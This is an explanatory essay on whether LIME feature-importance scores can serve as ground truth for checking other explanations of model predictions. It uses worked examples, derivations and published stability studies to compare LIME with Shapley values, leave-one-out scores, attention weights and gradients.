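# Can LIME feature-importance scores serve as ground truth for checking other explanations?

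## How LIME scores a prediction, and what a ground truth would have to be

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain single predictions of any classifier without looking inside it. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients form an attribution, a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues intended the scores for people deciding whether to trust a classifier. Other researchers have since used them as the standard for checking explanations from other sources, such as attention weights, trained explanation generators and the reasons language models give for their own answers.

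One early case is *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2018), which describes a system that answers a written question about an image and then writes a sentence explaining the answer. Asked which sport a picture shows, it answers "surfing", explains that the man is riding a wave on a surfboard, and links the nouns to objects in the image. Earlier systems had learned to imitate human explanations, and Wu and Mooney objected that this produced after-the-fact justifications that need not reflect what the system had done. They wanted explanations to mention the objects the answering network had used, so they filtered the human explanations in their training data. In their example, the filter keeps an explanation centred on a surfer and drops one centred on the waves, because the network based its answer on the surfer.

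The filter relied on Grad-CAM, a method that traces an answer back to image regions through the network's gradients. A good Grad-CAM score afterwards was therefore weak evidence of success, since the training had aimed at it, and Wu and Mooney also brought in LIME. For every correctly answered test question, LIME gave a weight $w_i$ to the objects in the image, and they computed

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i |w_i|\,\max_{j\in L}\cos(v_i,v_j)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

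where $v_i$ is the network's feature vector for object $i$ and $L$ is the set of objects that the explanation's words link to. In words: for each object that LIME selected, find the most similar object that the explanation mentions, and average those similarities using LIME's weights. With LIME limited to one, two or three objects, the full system scored 0.686, 0.705 and 0.678. A version trained on randomly drawn human explanations scored 0.601 with two objects and 0.574 with three. From the average of about 0.7, Wu and Mooney concluded that the explanations refer to parts of the image that "actually influenced the decision".

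The number supports that conclusion if LIME's weights correctly record what influenced the decision, because 0.7 then measures faithfulness on some scale. If the weights are instead another estimate with its own errors, 0.7 measures how far two estimates agree, and they can agree while both are wrong.

### From an input to a list of scores

LIME first recodes the input as features that can each be present or absent. For text, a feature is a distinct word, so by default LIME treats every "not" in a film review as one feature and removes them all together. For images, a feature is a superpixel, a contiguous patch of similar colour. *What does LIME really see in images*, a 2021 paper on the image version, describes the default patch-finding algorithm, quickshift, as a search for clusters of pixels in five dimensions, three of colour and two of position. For tables, a numerical column becomes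 a statement about which quarter of the training data the value falls in. In the iris flower dataset, one such feature is "petal length (cm) <= 1.60". A categorical column becomes a yes-or-no feature for whether the value is the same as in the original row.

This recoding limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Sepia is a property of the whole image, so no list of present and absent patches can express what the model responds to.

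LIME then generates perturbations, which are copies of the input with some features removed. For text, the released LIME code picks a number uniformly at random between one and the count of distinct words, then deletes that many words at random. For images, it hides each patch with probability one half. The reference value is whatever fills a hidden patch. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey, while the code uses the patch's own average colour, although a comment in the same file describes the average colour of the whole image. For tables, LIME draws replacement values from the statistics of the training data. Where a column has bins, the code turns a bin back into a number by sampling from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges.

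LIME then runs the model under study on every perturbed input and records the output, usually the probability of one class. It fits a separate linear model for each class that needs explaining.

Perturbations close to the original count for more in that fit. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight of a perturbation $z$ of the input $x$ to

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

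where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, the setting that decides how fast the weight falls with distance. The LIME code for text and images takes the square root of this expression, which has the same effect as making the kernel wider by a factor of about 1.4. It also uses cosine distance between the lists of present and absent features for both kinds of input, where the paper had proposed ordinary Euclidean distance for images. For text it multiplies the distances by 100 and sets the width to 25. For images it leaves the distances alone and sets the width to 0.25, so the two kernels are the same.

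LIME's default settings give substantial weight even to perturbations far from the original. A perturbation that keeps a share $p$ of the features lies at cosine distance $1-\sqrt{p}$ from the original and gets a weight of $\exp(-8(1-\sqrt{p})^2)$. The weight is 0.98 when a tenth of the features are removed, 0.50 when half are removed, and 0.14 when three quarters are removed. For images, LIME uses a coin flip to decide whether to hide each patch, so perturbations typically lose about half their patches. For a picture with 100 patches, roughly nineteen in twenty perturbations get a weight between 0.34 and 0.67, and practically none is close to the original. LIME's "local" explanation of an image is therefore fitted mostly to pictures with about half their content painted over.

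What remains is to choose the features and fit the line. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole task as one objective:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $z'$ is the list of zeros and ones that records which features the perturbation $z$ keeps, and $g$ is the surrogate, a simple model that approximates $f$ around this one input. The sum is the weighted squared error. The complexity penalty $\Omega$ is zero when $g$ uses at most $K$ features and infinite otherwise. An exact search over all sets of $K$ features would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select features with Lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit $g$ on the selected features by least squares.

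The code's defaults differ from this procedure. When the user asks for six features or fewer, it adds them one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit at each step. For more than six, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The final fit is a ridge regression, which adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss and so pulls every score somewhat towards zero.

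The API reference for the LIME package lists the following defaults, and the code for text and images matches it.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | distinct word | superpixel | quartile bin or category |
| Samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine (times 100) | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Features in the explanation | 10 | all (the cap is 100,000) | 10 |

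A post included with the LIME code shows how to read a coefficient. A random forest with 500 trees sorts newsgroup messages into atheism and Christianity with 92.4% accuracy on test data. It gives one message a 0.57 probability of atheism, and LIME assigns 0.14 of that to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both from the email header. Deleting the two words should therefore lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and according to the post, the forest's output is close to that. In this sense, a LIME score predicts how the output changes when a feature is removed. The example also shows why people value LIME, because the classifier was right about this message for a reason unrelated to religion, and its accuracy did not reveal this.

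### Faithfulness, and what is easily mistaken for it

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model's prediction depended on. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and an explanation can be plausible but wrong about the model. Wu and Mooney measured the two separately. For 1,000 correctly answered questions, they asked crowdworkers how well the highlighted image regions supported the answer, and about 70% of the ratings were positive. A crowdworker can see that a surfboard supports the answer "surfing" without knowing whether the network used the surfboard. Wu and Mooney also compared the system's highlighted regions with regions that human judges had marked. The version that came closest to the human marks had trained on all 29,000 human explanations with no filter for faithfulness. It also had about twice as much training data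 as the filtered versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone runs the method again under the same conditions. LIME draws its perturbations at random, and the package's test suite includes a check that passes only if two random seeds produce different scores for the same document. Ribeiro and colleagues nonetheless call the method "fairly robust to sampling noise". Stability alone doesn't show that a method is right, since one that ranked words alphabetically would be perfectly stable. But instability counts against a method, because when two runs contradict each other about the same prediction, at most one can be right.

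Local fit is harder to distinguish from faithfulness. It measures how well the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on the perturbations. The code returns it with every explanation as a weighted R-squared, the share of the variation in those outputs that the linear model captures. Ribeiro and colleagues propose estimating an explanation's faithfulness from the perturbations this way and showing the user the result. This fits their definition of local faithfulness, which is that the explanation matches how the model behaves in the vicinity of the input. A poor fit warns that the linear model is a bad summary of that behaviour. A good fit shows that the surrogate closely approximates the model on texts with words missing and pictures with patches painted over. Showing what the prediction on the intact input depended on requires a further argument that the model treats these damaged copies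 the same way as the original.

A ground truth is an answer that someone can show to be right without using the method under test. This is possible for attributions when the model is transparent, meaning that anyone can read off how it uses each feature, as with a small linear model or decision tree. If a decision tree uses only two columns to make a prediction, an attribution that credits a third is wrong, whatever other explanation methods return. Ribeiro and colleagues included a test on such models in the original LIME paper. Nobody can read a deep network this way, so researchers compare its explanations with a reference explanation, which serves as the standard whether or not anyone knows it to be right. Wu and Mooney use "ground truth" for the image regions that human judges had marked. Those marks may well be a ground truth about what people consider relevant, but they are only a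 reference explanation for what the network used. LIME's weights are also only a reference explanation until someone gives a reason to think them correct.

Leave-one-out scores are another candidate for ground truth. A feature's leave-one-out score is the change in the model's output when only that feature is removed from the input. These scores require one extra query per feature and no random sampling, but they can miss features that are redundant with each other.

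A feature's Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Computing it exactly takes too long for more than a few features, so KernelSHAP estimates it by fitting a weighted regression to perturbed inputs, as LIME does. The two methods differ mainly in how they weight those inputs.

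Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input. It requires access to the model's internals, and its scores depend on the reference input.

These methods can disagree without any of them malfunctioning. Suppose a model flags a complaint as urgent whenever it contains "refund" or "broken", and one complaint contains both. Removing either word alone doesn't change the prediction, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. The Shapley values are one half each. A linear fit to all four combinations of the two words, with equal weights, also gives one half each, but if the sample lacks the case where both words are missing, the same fit gives 0 for each. People who know exactly how this model works could still disagree about which scores are right, because "how much the prediction depended on this word" doesn't specify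 what should happen to the other word. A ground truth for attributions therefore requires a precise definition of what the scores measure, as well as a model whose workings people can read.

### The argument that the practice relies on

A researcher needs four premises to conclude that an explanation is faithful because it agrees with LIME, or unfaithful because it disagrees. Wu and Mooney's test shows what each premise requires in practice.

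1. The explanation under test and LIME make claims about the same thing. Wu and Mooney's sentences name objects, while LIME's weights estimate how the network's output moves when an object's features go missing. A sentence can mention a wave in order to say what the surfer is doing, without any claim that the wave carried weight in the answer. Wu and Mooney also let LIME switch off only the objects in the image, so its weights leave out whatever the network took from the wording of the question.

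2. LIME's limit score is that thing. The limit score is the value that a LIME coefficient approaches as the number of perturbations grows, with all settings fixed. In Wu and Mooney's set-up each object's features had a 0.4 chance of being blanked out, so the limit score describes how the network behaves on scenes with about 40% of their objects missing. If the network handles such scenes differently from complete ones, more sampling will not close the gap.

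3. The run and settings at hand estimate the limit score well. Wu and Mooney drew 256 perturbations per question, about a quarter of the package's default for images, for pictures with up to about 80 objects. In the most crowded pictures that is some three perturbations per object. They report averages over the test questions and no spread across repeated LIME runs. Averaging smooths the final figure, but noise in the individual weights still pulls it towards whatever score arbitrary objects would have received.

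4. The agreement measure separates right explanations from wrong ones. Wu and Mooney's score rewards the most similar object that the explanation mentions, so an explanation that points to the wrong surfer of two loses little. Mentioning an extra object can never lower the score. Because the formula uses absolute weights, an object that counted against the answer earns as much credit as one that counted for it. They do not report what randomly chosen objects would score, which leaves 0.7 without a floor to compare it with, and the version that never saw the faithfulness filter already reached about 0.6.

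A defender of the test could rely on the comparison between versions instead of the absolute score. The answering network was frozen throughout, so every version of the explanation generator was scored against the same LIME weights, apart from sampling noise. A change in LIME's errors therefore cannot explain the rise from 0.574 to 0.678 with three objects. This argument is better because it holds even if LIME is wrong, as long as its errors do not favour one version over another. But its errors could favour one version. If blanking out a large object disturbs the network more than the network's ordinary use of that object would warrant, LIME will overrate large objects, and a version that mentions them more often will look more faithful than it is.

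## What LIME's scores measure

If LIME could draw unlimited perturbations for every prediction, two runs would return identical scores, but those scores might still not be a proper standard for checking another explanation. That depends on the first two premises, that the explanation and LIME measure the same quantity and that LIME's score in the limit equals that quantity. Small examples worked out by hand can show how both premises can fail even without sampling noise.

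### The value that the scores approach

For images, LIME decides by a coin flip whether to hide each patch. Let $z_j$ be 1 when patch $j$ is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and let $f$ be the model's output. *What does LIME really see in images* contains a proof that the scores settle on fixed values as the number of perturbations grows, along with a formula for those values. When the kernel width is very large, so that all perturbations count equally, the formula reduces to

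$$\beta_j=2\,\big(E[f\mid z_j=1]-E[f]\big)$$

This is twice the gap between the model's average output on perturbations that show the patch and its average output on all perturbations.

The result follows from ordinary regression. Because LIME flips a separate coin for each patch, the patches are uncorrelated, and the least-squares coefficient of one patch is simply its covariance with the output divided by its variance. A fair coin has variance 1/4. The covariance is $E[z_jf]-E[z_j]E[f]$, which equals $\tfrac12E[f\mid z_j=1]-\tfrac12E[f]$, and dividing by 1/4 gives the formula. Half of the perturbations show the patch, so $E[f]$ is the midpoint between the average with the patch and the average without it. Substituting that in gives a simpler form:

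$$\beta_j=E[f\mid z_j=1]-E[f\mid z_j=0]$$

LIME's limit score for a patch is the model's average output with the patch visible minus its average output with the patch hidden, across all ways of hiding the other patches. The default kernel width gives somewhat more weight in these averages to pictures with fewer hidden patches.

Text needs a different formula because LIME draws the number of deleted words first instead of flipping a coin for each word, so words tend to survive together. If a perturbation of a long text still contains one particular word, it contains any other particular word with probability of about two thirds. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derived the limit score for this case up to a constant factor, and Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give the factor as 3. For a wide kernel and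 a text with many distinct words,

$$\beta_j\approx 3\Big(E[f\mid j\text{ present}]-\frac1d\sum_k E[f\mid k\text{ present}]\Big)$$

where $d$ is the number of distinct words. LIME thus compares a word with the other words in the same text, and not with the model's overall average. The difference matters. Take a model that outputs 1 if the text contains "refund" and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1 when "refund" is present and about 2/3 when any other given word is present. The formula gives "refund" a score of 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1 and every other word a score of about 0, as it should. Had the formula subtracted the overall average of 1/2, every irrelevant word would have scored 0.5.

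Limit scores also depend on the reference value. For a model that multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, *What does LIME really see in images* derives a patch's limit score as

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the patch, $\lambda_u$ is the model's weight for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value and $\bar\xi_u$ is its replacement. If the replacement is close to the original, the score is close to zero however large the weights are. In a test on a handwritten digit, the model had its largest weights in the lower right corner. That corner was black, the replacement colour was also black, and the corner scored zero. With the default replacement, the patch's own average colour, a patch of evenly blue sky barely changes when LIME "hides" it. A model that recognises beaches by their sky could get an explanation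 in which the sky hardly counts.

For this kind of model, hiding a patch has the same effect whatever else is hidden, so LIME, leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients summed over each patch all agree if they use the same reference value. On deep image classifiers, LIME and Integrated Gradients agree only partially. The methods' scores differ when the effect of one feature depends on which others are present.

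### One prediction, three sets of scores

Suppose a model outputs 1 when the input contains part 1 and at least one of parts 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. All three parts are present, so the output is 1.

LIME's coin flips produce eight combinations of parts, all equally often. The model outputs 1 on three of the four combinations that include part 1 and on none of the four that don't, so the limit score for part 1 is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. It outputs 1 on two of the four combinations that include part 2 and on one of the four that don't, the one with both parts 1 and 3. Part 2 therefore scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and by symmetry so does part 3.

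To compute the Shapley values, we add the three parts in each of the six possible orders. Part 1 turns the output from 0 to 1 in the four orders where it isn't added first. Part 2 does so only in the order 1, 2, 3, and part 3 only in the order 1, 3, 2. For the leave-one-out scores, removing part 1 takes the output to 0, while removing part 2 or part 3 alone changes nothing.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 1's share of the total |
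|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (limit score, wide kernel) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 60% |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 67% |
| Leave-one-out score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If a researcher scores explanations by the share of the reference weights they cover, an explanation that names only part 1 gets 100% with leave-one-out scores as the reference and 60% with LIME's. An explanation that names only parts 2 and 3 gets 0% and 40%, respectively. Neither measurement error nor uncertainty about the model causes this disagreement, since both sets of scores are correct and the model is fully known. Part 1 is the complete answer to which single removal would have changed this output, but an account of which parts the model responds to across incomplete versions of the input must also include parts 2 and 3.

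One formula covers all three methods. Each of them averages the change in output when feature $j$ joins a set $S$ of other features that are already present:

$$\text{score}_j=\sum_{S}w(S)\,\big[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\big]$$

The three scores differ only in the weight $w(S)$ they give each set $S$ of other features. A leave-one-out score puts all the weight on the set that contains every other feature, as the actual input does. LIME with coin-flip sampling and a wide kernel gives every set the same weight, so that full set gets 1/4 of the weight when the input has three features and 1/524,288 when it has twenty. Shapley values give the same total weight to every set size, so nearly complete and nearly empty sets count for more than they do in LIME.

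This lowers the scores of features that a model needs jointly. *What does LIME really see in images* analyses a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of some shape is lit. If the shape lies in a single patch, that patch scores 1 and all others score 0. If it extends over $p$ patches, hiding any of them takes the output to 0, and each gets a limit score of about $1/2^{p-1}$, because a patch affects the output only when the other $p-1$ are visible. LIME's scores for a handwritten digit, computed with the default kernel, were close to this prediction. The paper describes the importance as evenly divided between the patches, but the total also shrinks. Two patches get about a half each, while five get about a sixteenth each, which adds up to less than a third. A score can halve just because the patch-finding algorithm puts a sliver of the shape in an extra patch.

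The shrinkage can put features in a misleading order. Limit scores are linear in the model, so scaling or adding models scales or adds their scores. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 times the result of a five-patch shape detector, plus 0.1 if a sixth patch is visible. LIME's limit scores are 0.9/16 ≈ 0.056 for each shape patch and 0.1 for the sixth patch, so LIME ranks the sixth patch first. But hiding a shape patch in the actual picture lowers the output by 0.9, while hiding the sixth lowers it by only 0.1. The Shapley values, 0.18 for each shape patch and 0.1 for the sixth, also put the shape patches first. An explanation that included only the shape patches would fail a test that checked for LIME's top feature.

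### Different rules with the same scores

The complaint classifier from the previous section flagged a message if it contained "refund" or "broken", and in a message with both, each word scored 0.5. Suppose a second classifier flags a message only if it contains both words. With coin-flip sampling, its average output is 0.5 when "refund" is present and 0 when it is absent, so LIME again gives each word 0.5. The local fit also has the same R-squared, 2/3. The surrogates differ only in their intercept, which a comparison of feature scores ignores. Shapley values are also 0.5 for each word under both rules. Leave-one-out scores do separate the rules, since each word scores 0 when either word is enough and 1 when the classifier needs both.

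The same happens with longer rules. Mardaoui and Garreau study a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a review with all three words, coin-flip sampling gives limit scores of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, the same as in the three-part example above. But part 1 was necessary for the output in that example, whereas here deleting any single word, including "food", changes nothing. (LIME's usual sampling for text would give about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 for both rules.) In general, swapping every "and" in a rule for an "or", and every "or" for an "and", does not change the coin-flip scores. The claim "without that word it would have gone the other way" can be true under one rule and false under the swapped rule, and LIME's scores cannot show which rule the model follows.

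Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. With $d$ features, there are $2^d$ combinations of present and absent features, and the model can give a different output for each. The surrogate summarises those outputs in $d+1$ numbers, one per feature plus an intercept. With ten features, it summarises 1,024 outputs in 11 numbers. Infinitely many models therefore share any given list of limit scores.

LIME can even give scores of 0 to features that together fully determine the output. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad" or neither. Under coin-flip sampling, the average output is 1/2 with or without "not", and likewise for "bad", so both words score 0. Yet deleting either word from a review that says "not bad" would change the output from 1 to 0. The R-squared of the local fit is also 0, which at least signals a problem. R-squared gives no such warning for the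 "both" and "either" models, because it is middling and identical for the two.

### A surrogate that misses the prediction it explains

LIME minimises an average error over the perturbations, so the surrogate can be wrong about the original input. For the model that requires both "refund" and "broken", the limit surrogate has an intercept of −0.25 and predicts 0.75 for the full message, where the model outputs 1. For the model that requires at least one of the two words, the limit surrogate predicts 1.25, where the model also outputs 1.

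Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measured how large this gap is in practice. They trained neural networks with outputs from −1 to 1 on 16 tabular datasets, recoded the columns as two-valued features, and explained ten predictions from each network, 160 in all. They limited LIME to five features and gave it 5,000 perturbations per prediction, each with roughly a quarter of the features switched to the opposite value. LIME's surrogate never exactly matched the network's output at the explained input. An exact match would have been a coincidence, so the size of the gap is more informative than the number of mismatches. The average gap per dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, the gap was larger than 1.0, more than half the distance between the two labels.

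Koriche and colleagues propose linear explanations that must match the model's output at the explained input. In their example, a loan applicant gets an interest rate of 8%, and the explanation assigns −3 percentage points to her low debt ratio and +11 to her short credit history, which add up to her rate. LIME's surrogate often fitted the perturbations better than the best explanation of this kind that the researchers could find, and its advantage tended to be larger when its output at the explained input was further from the model's (a correlation of 0.92). In effect, LIME got a better average fit by being wrong about the prediction it was explaining, which is another reason not to equate a high R-squared with faithfulness.

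Requiring LIME's surrogate to match the model at the input can change the scores, even though the scores describe differences and the gap at the input might lie entirely in the intercept. In the two-word example with equally weighted perturbations, the constrained fit gives each word 2/3 when both words are needed and 1/3 when either is enough, whereas LIME gives the same scores for both rules. The constraint does not help in the three-part example, where LIME's surrogate already predicts exactly 1 for the full input and the scores stay at 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25.

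Koriche and colleagues also define a relevance error. It is the scaled average squared difference between the model's output at the explained input and its outputs on other inputs to which the explanation assigns the same total. They report that their methods consistently have a lower relevance error than LIME. Their methods are designed to keep this error low and LIME is not, so the comparison mainly confirms that the methods have different objectives.

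### Attention weights, gradients and LIME on the same model

Researchers have often used LIME and similar methods to judge attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to mix information from different words, which can look like importance scores. Whether the comparison makes sense depends on what each set of numbers means, and Lopardo and colleagues worked out both meanings for a model simple enough to analyse. The model turns each word into a value vector and averages those vectors using the attention weights. A final linear layer converts the average into a score, whose sign determines whether the review is classified as positive or negative. The full model runs several such mechanisms, called heads, in parallel and averages their results.

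For a model with one head, the limit score of the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac32\,W\big(\alpha_t v_t-\tilde\alpha_t\tilde v_t\big)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the word's attention weight, $v_t$ is its value vector and $W$ is the final layer. The symbols with a tilde are the weight and value vector of the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's position. LIME therefore measures what the word contributes to the output minus what the placeholder would have contributed, and this difference depends partly on the word's attention weight.

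Two words with the same positive attention weight can have different LIME scores. If the final layer turns the first word's value vector into a strong push towards "negative" and maps the second word's value vector to zero, LIME gives the first word a strongly negative score, while the second word's score consists only of the placeholder's term. The gradient differs from both attention weights and LIME scores because it describes how the output responds to a tiny change in a word's representation. Lopardo and colleagues show that the gradient has two parts, both proportional to the attention weight. One reflects the change in what the word contributes, and the other reflects the change in how much attention it attracts.

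Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME and gradients give more useful insights than attention weights, because attention weights don't reflect anything the model does afterwards. This is reasonable if the question is what moved the output. But if the question is how much of each word's value vector went into the average, the attention weights are the exact answer in this model and LIME's scores are wrong. The formula predicts a mismatch between the two even when each accurately measures its own quantity, so a mismatch can't show that either one is unfaithful.

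The formula assumes a long text in which no word repeats, but it still came close to the LIME package's output on a 99-token review with repeated words. It also assumes a model with a single layer. Practical language models have many layers, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could build up from one layer to the next.

### Behaviour and internal computation

LIME uses only the model's outputs, so its scores can't distinguish two models that give the same output on every input but work differently inside. Both models give the same outputs on LIME's perturbations, so their scores converge to the same values as the number of perturbations grows.

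It is easy to build two models that flag the same messages but compute the answer differently. One could detect "refund" and "broken" separately, add the two results, and flag the message if the sum is 2. Another could look for "refund" first, search for "broken" only if it finds "refund", and flag the message if it finds both. The statement "the model checked for 'refund' before it looked for 'broken'" is true only of the second model, but perturbing the input cannot reveal which model produced the answer. Shapley values and leave-one-out scores have the same limitation because they also use only outputs.

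A researcher can still use perturbations to test a claim about computation if the claim implies something about behaviour. If, according to a hiring model's explanation, the applicant's name played no part, deleting the name should leave the output unchanged in every context, and a single counterexample refutes the claim. A LIME score of zero is much weaker evidence for the claim, because positive and negative effects in different contexts can cancel, as they did for "not bad". Even if the name never affects the output, the model may have processed it and discarded the result, as the attention model does with the word that its final layer ignores.

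### The case for LIME's target

Much of the above could sound like a complaint that LIME measures something arbitrary, which would be unfair. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an explanation has to be verifiably consistent either with the underlying model or with the specific behavioural property that it targets. LIME's limit score meets the second condition. It has an exact definition, and for an input with few features anyone can calculate it by running the model on every combination. That is more than most of the field can offer. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model survey 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences, and only 11% of them formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. (The language model agreed with the researchers'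 own reading in 88% of 25 spot checks, so the figure is approximate.)

LIME's limit scores are also sensible in simple cases. If a text model only checks for one word, that word's limit score is 1 and every other word's is 0. If the model is linear in word frequencies, Mardaoui and Garreau find that each word's score is about 1.36 times its coefficient multiplied by its frequency weight in the text, so the ranking is unchanged. If either of two words is enough, LIME gives both positive scores, while leave-one-out gives both zero. LIME's scores are then more useful to an auditor who wants to know what the classifier reacts to.

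An average effect under removal also directly answers some practical questions. Someone who runs a classifier on forms that often arrive half empty may want to know how much a field helps on average when any of the others may be missing. If fields go missing independently about half the time, LIME's limit score with a wide kernel is the number they need, as long as the reference value matches how the system treats an empty field. Leave-one-out scores would measure only the effect of removing the field from a complete form.

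A researcher could therefore satisfy the first two premises by asking for an explanation that estimates this average effect and then comparing it with LIME. Explanations in ordinary sentences seldom include such an estimate. For example, "The man is riding a wave on a surfboard" doesn't describe how an answer would hold up across random subsets of the objects in the picture. And if the researcher defines the average effect as the thing to be explained, that average is the ground truth, and a LIME run with a limited number of perturbations is one estimate of it.

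## How much the scores vary between runs

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so even a researcher who accepts the limit score as the right standard has only an estimate of it. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of perturbations and on how well a linear surrogate fits the model's outputs.

### Why the error shrinks with the square root of the sample

The model under study normally gives the same output for the same input, so the noise comes from which perturbations a run draws. If the model were exactly linear in the features, any varied sample would give nearly the same coefficients. When the model isn't linear, the surrogate is off by some amount at most perturbations, and a run that draws too many of one kind gets skewed coefficients. These errors average out better with more perturbations. The variance of an average over $n$ independent draws is $1/n$ of the variance of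 a single draw, so the typical error is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and halving it takes four times as many perturbations.

With coin-flip sampling and equal weights, the standard error of a score (the typical distance between one run's score and the limit score) is approximately

$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{2\,s_f\sqrt{1-R^2}}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s_f$ is the standard deviation of the model's outputs on the perturbations and $R^2$ is the local fit. Kernel weights and LIME's sampling for text change the constant but not the square root. Very unequal weights have the same effect as a smaller sample.

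The three-part model from earlier outputs 1 when part 1 is present together with part 2 or part 3. This happens in three of the eight combinations, so the variance of its output is 3/8 × 5/8 ≈ 0.234. The surrogate, with scores of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, accounts for (0.75² + 0.25² + 0.25²)/4 ≈ 0.172 of that variance, which gives an R-squared of 0.73. The remaining variance is 0.0625, so the surrogate's typical error is 0.25 and each score has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of perturbations. The standard error is 0.05 with 100 perturbations, 0.016 with 1,000 and 0.007 with 5,000.

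Part 1 leads by 0.5, so practically every run puts it first, even with 100 perturbations. Parts 2 and 3 have equal limit scores, so chance decides which ranks higher, however many perturbations are used, and two runs agree on their order half the time. Kendall's tau is the number of feature pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when the two runs agree and 1/3 when they don't, so it averages 2/3 whether each run uses five thousand perturbations or five million. An explanation that ranks the parts 1, 2, 3 also averages 2/3 against LIME, even though a larger LIME sample could not expose any mistake in that ranking.

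Near-ties are almost as much of a problem. If the limit scores of parts 2 and 3 differed by 0.01 and the noise stayed about the same, a run with 5,000 perturbations would rank them in the wrong order about one time in thirteen. Lowering that to one time in forty would take about 9,600 perturbations. If the gap were ten times smaller, reaching the same error rate would take a hundred times as many.

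Having many features makes the problem worse because each one accounts for a smaller share of the output, while the standard error stays about the same. With $d$ features, the ratio of a typical score to its standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}$$

Wu and Mooney used about three perturbations per object in their most crowded pictures. If the surrogate captured half of the variation in the network's output, a typical weight for these pictures would be less than twice its standard error.

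### Repeated runs on real models

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, name three sources of uncertainty in LIME: the random sample, the choice of settings, and differences between inputs in how sensible the model looks. The third isn't noise. They ran LIME 100 times on messages that a simple word-based classifier had sorted into electronics and cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one message, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. For another, it selected mostly words with no evident connection to either topic, though the classifier may have relied on them.

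Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. The researchers call these explanations trustworthy because the runs agreed and LIME selected the same features for both defendants, but neither reason involves checking how the forest made its predictions.

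Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) found lower agreement in *S-LIME*. They trained a random forest with 500 trees to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements and ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 perturbations and five selected features per run. Only three features appeared consistently. In a further test with 20 runs, they measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. They also tested a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time. LIME treats these inputs as 600 separate columns.

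| Features compared | Breast tumour (30 columns) | Sepsis, patient 1 (600 columns) | Sepsis, patient 2 (600 columns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The tumour results look like the tie between parts 2 and 3. All runs had the same top two features but disagreed about which came first, and a 15-to-5 split among 20 runs would produce the 0.61. The result of a test that checked only whether an explanation named LIME's top feature would have depended on the random seed. In the sepsis test, LIME had fewer than two perturbations per column, and two runs seldom agreed on much. Feature selection adds to the instability because a feature near the cut-off drops out of the list when its score falls slightly.

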